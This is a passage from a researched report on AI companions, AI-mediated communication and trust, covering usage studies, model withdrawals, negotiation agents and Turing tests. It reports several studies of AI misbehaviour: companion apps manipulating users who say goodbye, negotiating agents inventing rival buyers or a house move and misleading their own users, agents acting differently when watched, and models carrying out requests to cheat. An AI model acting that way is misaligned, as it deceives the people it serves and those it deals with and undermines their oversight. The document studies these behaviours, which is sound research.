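The comparison group is also mixed, because Folk and Dunn's survey counts people as non-users if they ask ChatGPT for every recipe but never for company or personal advice. If everyday help from AI also reduces people's contact with others, as Zhao's trial suggests, some of these non-users have already become lonelier because of it. The survey would then underestimate the total effect of chatbots, even if it measured the effect of social use correctly.

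## Usage records and abrupt changes to companion products

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, but AI companies can also study the conversations themselves. Their records show how often people discuss personal matters with a chatbot, but not whether those people also spend time with friends.

### Sorting conversations automatically

OpenAI and Anthropic have language models sort conversations, so no employee needs to read them. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) applied 25 automatic classifiers to more than three million ChatGPT conversations. Five broad classifiers checked for loneliness, vulnerability, self-doubt, dependence and compulsive use. When one of these found a match, narrower classifiers checked for specific behaviour. For one of the narrower classifiers, a language model reads part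 of a conversation and answers yes, no or unsure to whether the assistant's last message contains a pet name such as "honey". The answer should be no for the team's sample exchange, in which a user calls ChatGPT their best friend and the assistant replies "Neat!"

The results broadly matched users' descriptions of themselves. Among about 400 people who also answered a survey, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often.

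Emotional use was concentrated in a small group. Phang's team studied about 6,000 of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Even in this group, a typical classifier for emotional use flagged fewer than 1% of most people's conversations, though for a few people it flagged more than half.

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted messages by topic in a similar way in *How People Use ChatGPT*, the source of the 1.9% figure for relationships and personal reflection. Another 0.4% of messages concerned games or role-play, according to United Nations University. Messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of the total, so most use of ChatGPT outside work is for other things, such as practical guidance.

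Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) gives similar figures. About 2.9% of 4.5 million conversations involved emotional or personal needs, including coaching, counselling and relationship advice. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. But Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic role-play, so records from Replika or Character.AI would probably look very different. In longer conversations, people who came for coaching or counselling sometimes began to use Claude for companionship, which fits the earlier prediction that personal talk grows out of practical use.

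Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of conversations from March and April 2026 asked for personal guidance. This is roughly double the figure the company published a year earlier, but the two aren't directly comparable because guidance included decisions about health, careers and money. Relationships accounted for 12% of the guidance conversations, or about 0.7% of all conversations. Another Claude model judged the replies sycophantic in 25% of the relationship conversations, compared with 9% of all guidance conversations.

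In the same study, 22% of people mentioned also looking for support elsewhere, such as from friends, family or professionals. Researchers can't measure instrumental displacement from the transcripts alone, because the transcripts can't show whom people would have asked if they hadn't had Claude.

Users' ratings of their conversations aren't a reliable sign of whether those conversations were good for them. Anthropic searched about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that users were giving up control over their own decisions. The Decoder reports that users at first rated the conversations with these signs favourably.

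Companies also choose what to study in their usage records and which findings to publish. In February 2026 Anthropic began a pilot with a few outside groups, including METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The outside researchers write a fixed set of questions, and Claude answers them about a sample of conversations.

### A small share of a billion people

The percentage of messages that are personal does not measure how many people send them. Suppose a billion people each send 50 messages a week. If each person sends one personal message, 2% of messages are personal. The figure is also 2% if 20 million people send only personal messages and the rest send none. Phang's results suggest that a small group sends a large share of the emotional messages.

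ChatGPT users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day at the time of Chatterji's study, so the 1.9% about relationships and personal reflection still amounted to more than 47 million a day.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users, or 1.5 million per billion, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

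The estimate is uncertain because rare conditions are hard to count. Suppose a million of those billion users are strongly attached, and the classifier finds 700,000 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.08% of everyone else, that adds about 800,000 people. The total is about 1.5 million, or 0.15% of users, but just over half of the people flagged are not strongly attached, and the classifier missed 300,000 who are. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and expects its estimates to change as its methods improve.

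### Replika removes erotic role-play

Records of ordinary use show little about how much an AI companion matters to someone. When a company suddenly changes or withdraws a companion, it creates a natural experiment for studying this.

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika then removed erotic role-play for users worldwide. Companions that used to flirt back now answered "let's change the subject". On Reddit, some users described heartbreak, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In late March, the company let people who had signed up before February restore their old companions.

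De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, used software to classify 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023 as positive, negative or neutral. After the removal, positive posts rose from about 24 to 60 a day and negative posts from about 23 to 141. The negative share of all posts rose from about 25% to 38%. No similar rise occurred in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so the removal very probably caused it.

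The researchers describe the reaction as mourning and worse mental health, but they measured the wording of posts, not symptoms. Daily posts also roughly quadrupled, which suggests that the change drew people with complaints. Only 3,784 people wrote the posts, while Replika had about 2.5 million active users. The posts don't show whether the rest were unaffected, or too upset or embarrassed to write.

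The team also surveyed 101 users, who felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend but less close than to a close relative. Another 120 users rated how much they would mourn various losses on a 100-point scale. The average was 75 for a pet, 64 for Replika and 55 for a favourite game character. The researchers recruited both groups through Replika communities, where devoted users are probably overrepresented.

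### OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o twice

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model since May 2024, with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice.

Some users described the first withdrawal as a bereavement. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes a comment from a Japanese user who had "cried all morning". Other users had lost a tool they used for work, or objected to losing the choice of model.

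*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days in August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages up to March 2026 and used a language model to classify them. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an emotional connection, 29% mentioned users' rights, and 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent.

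These studies can show why people protested, but not how common their feelings were. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, which averaged about ten posts each. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in 2025, according to OpenAI, so Wu's accounts amount to fewer than one user in 100,000. People who preferred GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag, and some who missed GPT-4o might never have posted about it.

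OpenAI (2026) justified the final withdrawal of GPT-4o by saying only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. This figure probably understates the model's appeal, because the company had restored it only for paying customers. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it.

Many users complained that newer GPT models were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this complaint across generations of the models and did not find that empathy had changed. Users could still have lost a familiar way of talking that an empathy score doesn't measure.

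### When a company controls the other party

The company behind an AI companion can change or discontinue it for every user on the same day. A telephone company could cut off a customer's line, but it couldn't change the personality of the person at the other end. When families gave up their telephones in the Depression, the people they used to call were still there.

A company can also switch models in the middle of a conversation. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might do this when a conversation turned emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. Model withdrawals are also now routine. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT four weeks after it removed GPT-4o.

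Users can also benefit from a company's control over its AI, because the company can correct the AI's bad advice faster than anyone can correct a friend's. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. The company estimated that a later update cut undesirable replies about emotional reliance by about 80%.

Lai describes a study by Banks of how users reacted when the companion app Soulmate closed. Some grieved as if someone had died, and others tried to recreate the same character on another service. Users are more likely to try this if they think of the companion as a personality that can run on any software.

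### Character.AI's bankruptcy

No published study seems to have followed the teenagers who lost access when Character.AI banned open-ended chat for minors, so we don't know whether they turned to friends, moved to another app or felt worse.

Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and then put its app and user data up for sale. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that 42 state attorneys general objected, saying the data included chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft sale contract left out all nine conditions on user data that the states had requested.

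Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which an investment firm set up in November, won the bankruptcy auction for Character.AI's app and ongoing business. It offered more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The sale still needs court approval. Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the app will keep running under its new owner.

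A companion app's characters may survive when the app changes owners. The new owner can also acquire years of users' private conversations, whereas old telephone companies had no recordings of customers' calls to sell.

### What companion apps say at goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that users said goodbye to the chatbot before leaving in 12% to 23% of conversations in three datasets, and in more than half of some very long ones. A company that wants people to stay could use the goodbye to delay them.

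The researchers audited six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say something like "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times per app and judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
| --- | --- |
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
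| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average was 37.4% excluding Flourish, the well-being app from the earlier student trial. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the companion hinted at a secret, claimed to need the user, or described grabbing the user's arm.

No real user wrote these farewells, although the abstract calls them "real farewells". The audit is good evidence of how the apps reply to new users, but weaker evidence of what their makers intended. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend may try to keep a user from leaving without any instruction from the company. The audit also lacked a human comparison, which matters because hosts often say "You're leaving already?" to guests, and few people would call that manipulation.

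An experiment then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. After 15 minutes with a chatbot, 1,161 adults sent a farewell and received one of six replies at random. People who got a plain goodbye stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. Those who were told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When the chatbot claimed to need the user, people stayed for 42 seconds.

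People stayed because they were curious or annoyed enough to answer back, and many were being polite, but enjoyment did not explain it. In a sample of those who kept writing, 75% repeated that they were leaving. De Freitas and colleagues report that manipulative farewells increased engagement up to 14 times, but the increase is that large because people who got a plain goodbye hardly stayed at all. A delay of about 80 seconds would matter little once, though it could add up for someone who says goodbye every night. In a further experiment, manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to quit the app, so a company that uses them may lose customers.

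### Two cases

Vera, a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts, began using AI in 2023 for small tasks such as working out the calories in her dogs' food. In November 2025, she and "Teddy", a customised version of Claude, declared their love for each other. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) reports that Vera is unemployed, has an autoimmune disorder and has struggled to make friends since moving away from her family. Her husband works a lot. She described her options as "either talking to myself or the dogs, or talking to the chatbot", and said Teddy helps her vent.

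Rob, a software engineer, had been with "Lani" for 18 months. The relationship began while he was caring for two sick relatives and felt that his own family and support system were failing him. He told Tait that if a friend had offered to discuss his troubles over lunch, "absolutely, I would have pursued that". Rob wrote Lani's software himself, and it uses several language models, so he probably depends less than Vera on one company's decisions.

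Both accounts fit the compensation hypothesis, since each person turned to a chatbot when human support was missing. But they cannot show whether the chatbot made human support easier or harder to find later. The article's claims that Vera's self-esteem improved and that Rob learned to accept praise come from text the chatbots generated, which is not evidence that either happened.

In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also found both benefits and harms in a larger collection of users' accounts. They extracted 11,245 benefits and 10,852 harms from 248,830 Reddit posts about AI companions. Users more often mentioned changes in mood and strong attachment when describing romantic companions, and disruption to relationships or personal goals when describing companions that acted as coaches. The posts came from enthusiasts' forums, so the balance between benefits and harms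 may differ among other users.

### Attachment, addiction or neither

In an *Addictive Behaviors Reports* review of 12 studies of social robots and chatbots, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues doubt that researchers have shown these bonds to be attachment or addiction (Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*). For attachment, they looked for evidence that people want to stay close to the AI, turn to it for comfort, use it as a secure base and feel distress when separated from it. For addiction, they looked for signs such as losing control of the habit, neglecting other priorities and continuing despite harm. The studies didn't provide enough evidence of either, although people did form bonds that mattered to them.

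The review is a useful check on loose use of the word "attachment". Someone who chats to Replika every evening may simply enjoy it. Grief after an update does not establish the other parts of attachment, since people are also upset when a favourite television series ends.

But attachment could still be present even though the 12 studies did not show it, especially if most never tested for all four signs. The review was not exhaustive, and the records of its original database search no longer existed. It also grouped evidence on simple care robots and modern chatbots, although it tried to separate them in its analysis. A better study would follow people who choose to use companions and test each person against all the criteria before and after a company changes the product. It should also cover their human relationships, because someone can be in full control of their companion use and still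 spend fewer evenings with friends.

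## Experiments with AI that writes or speaks for people

Researchers use the term AI-mediated communication for conversations between people in which an AI helps shape the messages. They can ask the people on both sides how the conversation went.

AI that writes or speaks for people may do very little. *AI as a moral crumple zone* (Hohenstein and Jung, 2020) includes spelling correction and automatic translation in this category. Other systems suggest short replies, draft whole messages or mediate between people who disagree. The most independent systems are agents, which deal with other people or their agents while the user does something else. Users who tap a suggested reply have at least read it, but they may never see the messages an agent sends while negotiating the price of a bicycle for them.

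### Suggested replies

Suggested replies are short answers that email and messaging apps offer for people to send with one tap. By 2017 they made up 12% of messages sent through Gmail, according to Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*. In their experiment, 219 pairs of online workers discussed a policy issue by text for about seven minutes. The researchers randomly chose whether each person, independently of their partner, would be offered replies from Google's software. Participants could not see whether their partner had this feature or which messages came from it.

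Suggested replies made up 14.3% of messages on average, and people who had the feature sent 10.2% more messages per minute. The team compared people whose partners had the feature with people whose partners lacked it. Comparing heavy users with light users could be misleading, because friendly people might use suggestions more often. The team then divided the difference in ratings between the two groups by the difference in how many suggested replies they received, much as the economists did in the German broadband study. By this estimate, people felt closer to partners who used more suggestions and found them more cooperative. The estimate is imprecise. For cooperation, the 95% confidence interval runs from less than a fifth of the estimated effect to almost twice that effect.

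The more people suspected their partners of using AI suggestions, the less cooperative and more domineering they found them, even after the researchers adjusted for actual use. Suspected use correlated only weakly with actual use, at 0.22. The researchers did not assign suspicion at random, so it may not have caused the bad ratings. Someone with a curt partner may dislike the partner first and then conclude that software wrote the replies.

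A second experiment gave each of 291 pairs Google's suggestions, only positive suggestions, only negative suggestions or none. Negative suggestions made conversations more negative than Google's or the positive ones did. Google's suggestions did not make conversations detectably warmer than having none. When the researchers excluded the suggested messages from the analysis, the groups hardly differed, so people had not changed how they wrote their own messages. But in the first experiment, people wrote more warmly in their own words when their partners used more suggestions. The evidence that suggested replies speed up conversation is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make it warmer.

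### Blaming the software

An intermediary can also change whom people blame when a conversation goes badly. Hohenstein and Jung asked 113 students to chat with a partner and then agree on who should get a place in a lifeboat. The partner secretly worked for the researchers and followed a script, either agreeing with the student or obstructing any decision. Some students used WhatsApp and others used Allo, a Google app that suggested replies.

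When the talks failed, WhatsApp users assigned 83.5% of the responsibility to their partner, while Allo users assigned 64%. Both groups assigned little to themselves. Allo users assigned about 16% to the AI, even though their partner had not used any suggested replies. They also trusted their partner more than WhatsApp users did, whether the talks succeeded or failed.

The AI absorbed blame for a person, which the researchers compare to a "moral crumple zone". That term describes how people blame a human operator when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

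The questionnaire may have produced some of this effect. Allo users could divide responsibility among themselves, their partner and the AI, while WhatsApp users had only the first two options, and people may give a few points to any option they see. A few students also gave the AI a large share, and its average fell to 7.5% after the researchers trimmed the extreme answers. With only about 24 students in each group, the result is suggestive at best. If it holds up, suggested replies could keep one clumsy message from ending a friendship, but they could also give rude people an excuse.

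### What a friend's effort shows

Wei, Kang and Liu (2023) argue in *What if I Use Help for This?* that keeping up a relationship requires sincere effort from both people, and that help from AI or another person may reduce that effort too much.

In *Artificial intelligence and perceived effort in relationship maintenance* (2023), the same three researchers tested how people react to such help. They asked 208 people to imagine a close friend who offered them support, gave them advice or marked their birthday, either alone, with AI or with another person's help. People who read that the friend had used AI thought the friend had made less effort. They were also less satisfied with the friendship and less certain of the friend's commitment to it.

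The study found no significant difference between help from another person and help from AI. This suggests that people object more to the lack of effort than to the use of AI. However, with about 70 people in each group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.5 standard deviations, so it would probably have missed a small one.

AI can make both kind words and silence weaker evidence of whether someone cares. Suppose a man who has lost his job thinks there is a 50% chance that an old colleague cares about him. If 80% of caring colleagues and 20% of indifferent ones would send a warm note, receiving one raises his estimate to 80%, and not receiving one lowers it to 20%. If AI leads 70% of indifferent colleagues to send one, while caring colleagues remain at 80%, receiving a note raises his estimate only to 80 ÷ (80 + 70), or about 53%, and not receiving one lowers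 it only to 40%.

Close friends lose much less when a note is written with AI. If the recipient was already 95% sure that a friend cared, a note would raise this to about 99% without AI and 96% with it. AI-written notes should therefore do the most damage to weak ties, where people have little other evidence that the other person cares. Taylor may resemble a weak tie because participants had never met Taylor, even though the researchers described Taylor as a close friend.

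The calculation also assumes the man knows how many people use AI. If he doesn't, a note will still make him 80% confident, and he will often be wrong. Hohenstein's participants were in a similar position, since they responded well to suggested replies they couldn't identify.

AI might also help caring people who can't find the right words. Suppose it raised the share of them who write a note from 80% to 95%, while the share of indifferent people who do so stayed at 20%. If the two groups were equal in size, the chance that a note came from someone who cares would rise slightly, from 80% to 83%. The review *Human 2.0?* describes a trial in which AI suggestions helped people write more empathetic replies to someone seeking support, especially those who found this hard at first. Ohio State University's *Researcher Spotlight* on Bingjie Liu, who led the Taylor study, reports that people often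 put more effort into refining AI-assisted messages than into writing alone. But recipients can't see that effort and may assume the sender made little.

### Feeling heard, until the label

Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak separated the effect of a message's wording from the effect of who people thought wrote it. In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), they gave people a reply from either AI or a human and sometimes mislabeled its source. The AI replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did. They were also better at identifying emotions, and offered more emotional support and fewer practical suggestions. However, people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI.

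Wakslak said in USC Marshall School of Business' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard* that the two effects were about the same size. AI and human replies therefore made people feel equally heard when the labels were accurate, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

If the effects of who wrote a reply and who people believe wrote it simply add together, people feel most heard when AI writes the reply and they believe a human did. So someone who wants to comfort a friend has a reason to use AI and hide it. The friend may feel better at first, but worse after finding out that AI wrote the message.

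The comparison favoured AI in one way, because the human replies came from untrained people. Friends and relatives may also lack training, but they know the person's history. The penalty for labelling a reply as AI may shrink if more people come to view AI favourably, since it was smaller among those who already did.

Suspicion that AI was involved can affect how people receive human messages. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes an experiment in which AI wrote every reply, but some were labeled as human. The more people suspected that AI had edited a supposedly human reply, the less empathetic they found it. The paper also finds that people tend to choose a human when they can, although they rate the AI's empathy higher. They seem to want something from a human reply besides good wording.

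### Mediating between people who disagree

People in an argument may care less about who chose the words, as long as the other side listens. For *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues recruited 1,574 Americans in October 2022 to discuss gun laws online with someone who disagreed with them. In some of the chats, one partner had an assistant built on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. The assistant intercepted some of that person's messages and offered three rewordings of each. One restated the other side's point, one acknowledged that the other person's view was legitimate, and one was more polite. The writer could send a rewording, edit it or keep the original. Writers accepted a rewording two-thirds of the time.

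In chats long enough for the AI assistant to make at least one suggestion, the partners of people who had the assistant rated the conversation about 4 percentage points better than people in unassisted chats did. They were also about 2.5 points more willing to respect their opponents' right to argue their case, and about 6 points more in chats that ran to full length. The people who had the assistant also became more willing to respect that right, but didn't find the conversation any better. The researchers intended the assistant not to change anyone's views on gun laws, and it didn't.

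The 6-point figure is less certain. Only 44% of participants were in full-length chats, so the figure is reliable only if the assistant didn't affect who stayed. The trial also had no group that only had to reread a message before sending it, and a pause alone might prevent some insults. The team found no lasting effect when it contacted participants again nearly three months later. That is unsurprising after one short chat with a stranger, but relatives who argue about politics every month could use such an assistant every time.

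*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI mediator. Members of a group each submitted an opinion on a social or political question. The AI wrote a statement that the group might agree on, the members criticised it, and the AI revised it. Across 5,734 participants, people preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and found them clearer and less biased. Results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly that reflected the makeup of the British population.

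Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* reports that people chose the AI's statement over the human one 56% of the time, a modest preference. The AI's statements presented the majority's position better than the human ones did and included minority views about equally well. Disagreement fell after AI-mediated discussions but not after discussions with no mediator. This suggests that AI mediation reduced disagreement more than no mediation did, but not that it worked better than a skilled human mediator.

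*Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. That matters even more within families. Two sisters dividing their late mother's furniture could each send an AI system a list of what they want and get a fair result without ever talking to each other about their mother. They might be grateful for that if they barely speak, but if they are close, they would lose a conversation they might have valued more than the furniture.

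### Agents that deal with each other

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes, and the agents then traded for a week with no human involvement. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one that left an employee with a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

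The agents also arranged a social meeting, with one offering a free day with its user's dog and another accepting for a colleague. One agent wrote that it had been busy moving house, which Anthropic suspects was the model playing the part of a human online. The two colleagues and the dog did meet, but the invented move could have caused confusion if one colleague had asked the other about it.

Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people got a weaker model. The stronger model earned about $2.68 more when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. People with the weaker model did not seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 among people with the stronger model. Twenty-eight people had the stronger model in one of these markets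 and the weaker model in the other, and 17 of them preferred their results with the stronger one. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

Perhaps nobody in these markets resented a colleague for driving a hard bargain, but people differed in how they wanted to treat their colleagues. One wanted "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler", while another told the agent to start with very low offers. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no detectable effect on prices. Other work suggests that the person an agent represents still affects the results. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Imas and colleagues in which AI did the bargaining, yet results varied considerably from one person to another.

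Agents also know little about the people they represent. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees gave away books through agents after chatting with Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read. Each person also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, and a mistake would only leave the user with a dull book.

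An agent with as little information could make worse mistakes if it screened phone calls or chose whom its user should date. A call screener might ask unknown callers why they were calling. Many of the Jamaicans Horst and Miller studied would have had no good answer, because they were calling just to keep in touch.

### When the user is watching

In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is safer to have users supervise their agents. They ran 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight models and seven bargaining games. In half of the negotiations, each agent received its user's preferences as written instructions. In the other half, one agent could consult its user, played by another language model, while negotiating and needed the user's consent to a deal.

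Agents with a user present won payouts 13.7% higher on average. They also misbehaved towards the other side about twice as often, for example by mentioning rival buyers who did not exist. Some of this was error rather than deceit, as when an agent said an offer had risen by $1,000 when it had risen by $200. In 14.3% of games with a user present, the agent also misled or pressured its own user. One falsely claimed to have sent a counteroffer.

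Users who answered every question with a phrase such as "I'll leave it to you" got no higher payout, but the extra misbehaviour remained. Misbehaviour was unrelated to payout, so the agents weren't simply cheating to get better deals, and a user who looked only at the price would not detect the misbehaviour.

Only one side had a user in these games. When two sides haggle over the price of a single object, the seller's gain is largely the buyer's loss, so the advantage might disappear if both sides had users, though the misbehaviour might continue. Simulated users may also be easier or harder to mislead than real ones, which only a trial with people could show.

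### Asking a machine to cheat

Delegating to a machine can also make people less honest. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people more for reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they had to tell a machine which number to report for each roll, about 75% were honest. When they instead instructed it by setting a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", only about 15% were honest.

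The researchers think a vague goal lets people profit from cheating without having to spell it out. The dial may explain part of the last result, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so someone who picked a setting at random would be counted as honest 14% of the time. The pattern held when the team analysed the reported numbers instead, but random settings would inflate those too.

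In a later experiment, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked the machine for it no more often than the human. Across this task and another about evading tax, humans carried out roughly 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, although they were paid to comply, while four language models carried out roughly 60% to 95%.

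Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating the most, while general reminders about honesty often failed. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may behave differently.

Neither task involved friends, but people could use an agent to tell friends small lies in much the same way. Someone who tells an agent "get me out of dinner on Saturday without upsetting Sam" has set a goal, and the agent may invent a sick child to achieve it. A flatmate asked to phone Sam with that story might refuse, or suggest going to the dinner. After both delegating the task and doing it themselves, 74% of Köbis's participants said they would prefer to do it themselves next time, including most of those who had cheated.

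## Experiments and surveys on trust among strangers

AI-written messages may also affect how much people trust strangers. Researchers measure this generalised trust mainly with a survey question and a game, and either could miss a change that AI causes.

### A question and a game

In the usual survey question about trust, respondents choose between saying that most people can be trusted and saying that one needs to be careful. These answers are compatible, since someone can believe that nine people in ten are honest and still lock the front door. Respondents also decide for themselves who "most people" are, so a woman who thinks of her neighbours may give the same answer every year even if she has stopped replying to strangers online.

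In the trust game, one player receives real money, say $10, and can send any part of it to a stranger. *Social Priors* (2026) describes the standard version, in which the researchers triple the amount sent and the stranger can return some of it. If the first player sends all $10, the stranger gets $30. Both end up with $15 if the stranger returns half, but the first player has nothing if the stranger keeps everything.

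People can send money in a trust game for reasons other than trust. Some may be generous and not expect any back, and others may enjoy the gamble. Researchers can check for generosity with a dictator game, in which the stranger cannot return anything, and for a taste for risk by letting a random device decide how much comes back. As *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models* points out, the trust game also reduces trust to a few numerical choices with fixed payoffs. Players know how much they can lose, whereas someone answering an advertisement for a flat may not know whether the flat exists.

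### Hosts whom readers suspect of using AI

Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, asked people to imagine choosing a host on a site like Airbnb and to rate ten hosts' trustworthiness from 0 to 100. Real hosts had written all the profiles. In the first experiment, the researchers told some participants that AI had written every profile and told the others that the hosts had. Both groups gave an average rating of 66.6.

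In the second experiment, participants were told that AI had written some of the profiles, but not which ones. They trusted a host less the more strongly they suspected AI had written the profile. For hosts with good profiles, each step on a six-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely AI-generated" was associated with a trust rating about 2.5 points lower. People may also have suspected AI because they already disliked a profile, so a third experiment used profiles that earlier raters had found typical of either AI or a person.

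When participants believed the profiles came from a mix of human and AI sources, ratings of hosts with AI-like profiles fell relative to those with human-like profiles. The drop was 3.1 points without labels, 4.4 points with labels, and 5.0 points when participants had to guess each profile's source before rating the host, or roughly 0.2 to 0.3 SD. Some participants thought hosts who used AI were lazy, and one wondered what else such a host would be lazy about.

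Average trust across all hosts hardly changed. It was an estimated 70.2 when participants thought people had written everything, 70.9 with an unlabelled mixture and 70.0 with a labelled one. It fell noticeably, to 67.8, only when participants had to guess the source first. Suspicion in this experiment therefore mostly changed which hosts people trusted, and the hosts who lost trust had only written in a style that readers associated with machines. The experiments measured only ratings, so we don't know whether anyone would have booked a different room.

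### False cues and the Turing test

Readers' ideas about how machines write are mostly wrong. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked 4,600 people to judge whether a person or an AI had written job, dating and hosting profiles. In the three main experiments, participants were right 50% to 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Paying them for correct answers or telling them after each answer whether it was right hardly improved their accuracy.

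Participants tended to take family stories and the word "I" as signs of a human writer, though neither reliably indicated who had written the profile. They took grammatical mistakes, long words and unusual phrases as signs of AI, but all three were more common in profiles written by people. Nonsense and repetition did indicate AI. When other workers judged only whether a profile was nonsensical or repetitive, a simple rule based on their answers identified the source 58.8% of the time.

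An AI system can exploit the false cues. The team selected AI-written profiles with features that readers associated with people, and readers judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with only 51.7% of the profiles that people had written. The AI systems in these experiments were much weaker than today's.

AI can pass as human in short text conversations as well as in profiles. In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to pick the person. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports results from five-minute tests. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, well above the 50% expected if they could not tell it from a person. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

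GPT-4.5 passed as human well only when researchers told it to act like an introverted young person who used slang. Without that instruction, judges picked it as the human over a real person 36% of the time. A scammer could easily write a similar instruction. In a repeat of the experiment with 15-minute conversations, judges picked GPT-5 over the real person 59% of the time. People who knew more about AI or often used chatbots were no better at spotting the AI.

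Most judges made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions. They did best when they typed nonsense or told the other party to "ignore all previous instructions", though few people would do this with strangers in everyday life. Students judging fellow students did somewhat better than online workers, perhaps because they could ask about campus life, but most of them still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over the real student.

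Judges in a Turing test know that one of their two conversation partners is a machine, and people without that warning are probably easier to fool. Jones concluded in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that people should be "much less confident" that a stranger they meet online is human. Speech was harder to imitate than text, at least until recently. No system that could hold a spoken conversation passed the test in *Human or Machine?* (February 2026). But someone faking a short call from a bank doesn't have to fool a judge who is looking for a machine.

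### When a partner might be a machine

If people can't tell machines from humans, they might trust every stranger a little less. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*. Their 2,905 participants played five games for money, including a trust game. In some rounds, ChatGPT decided for one of the two players, who still received the winnings.

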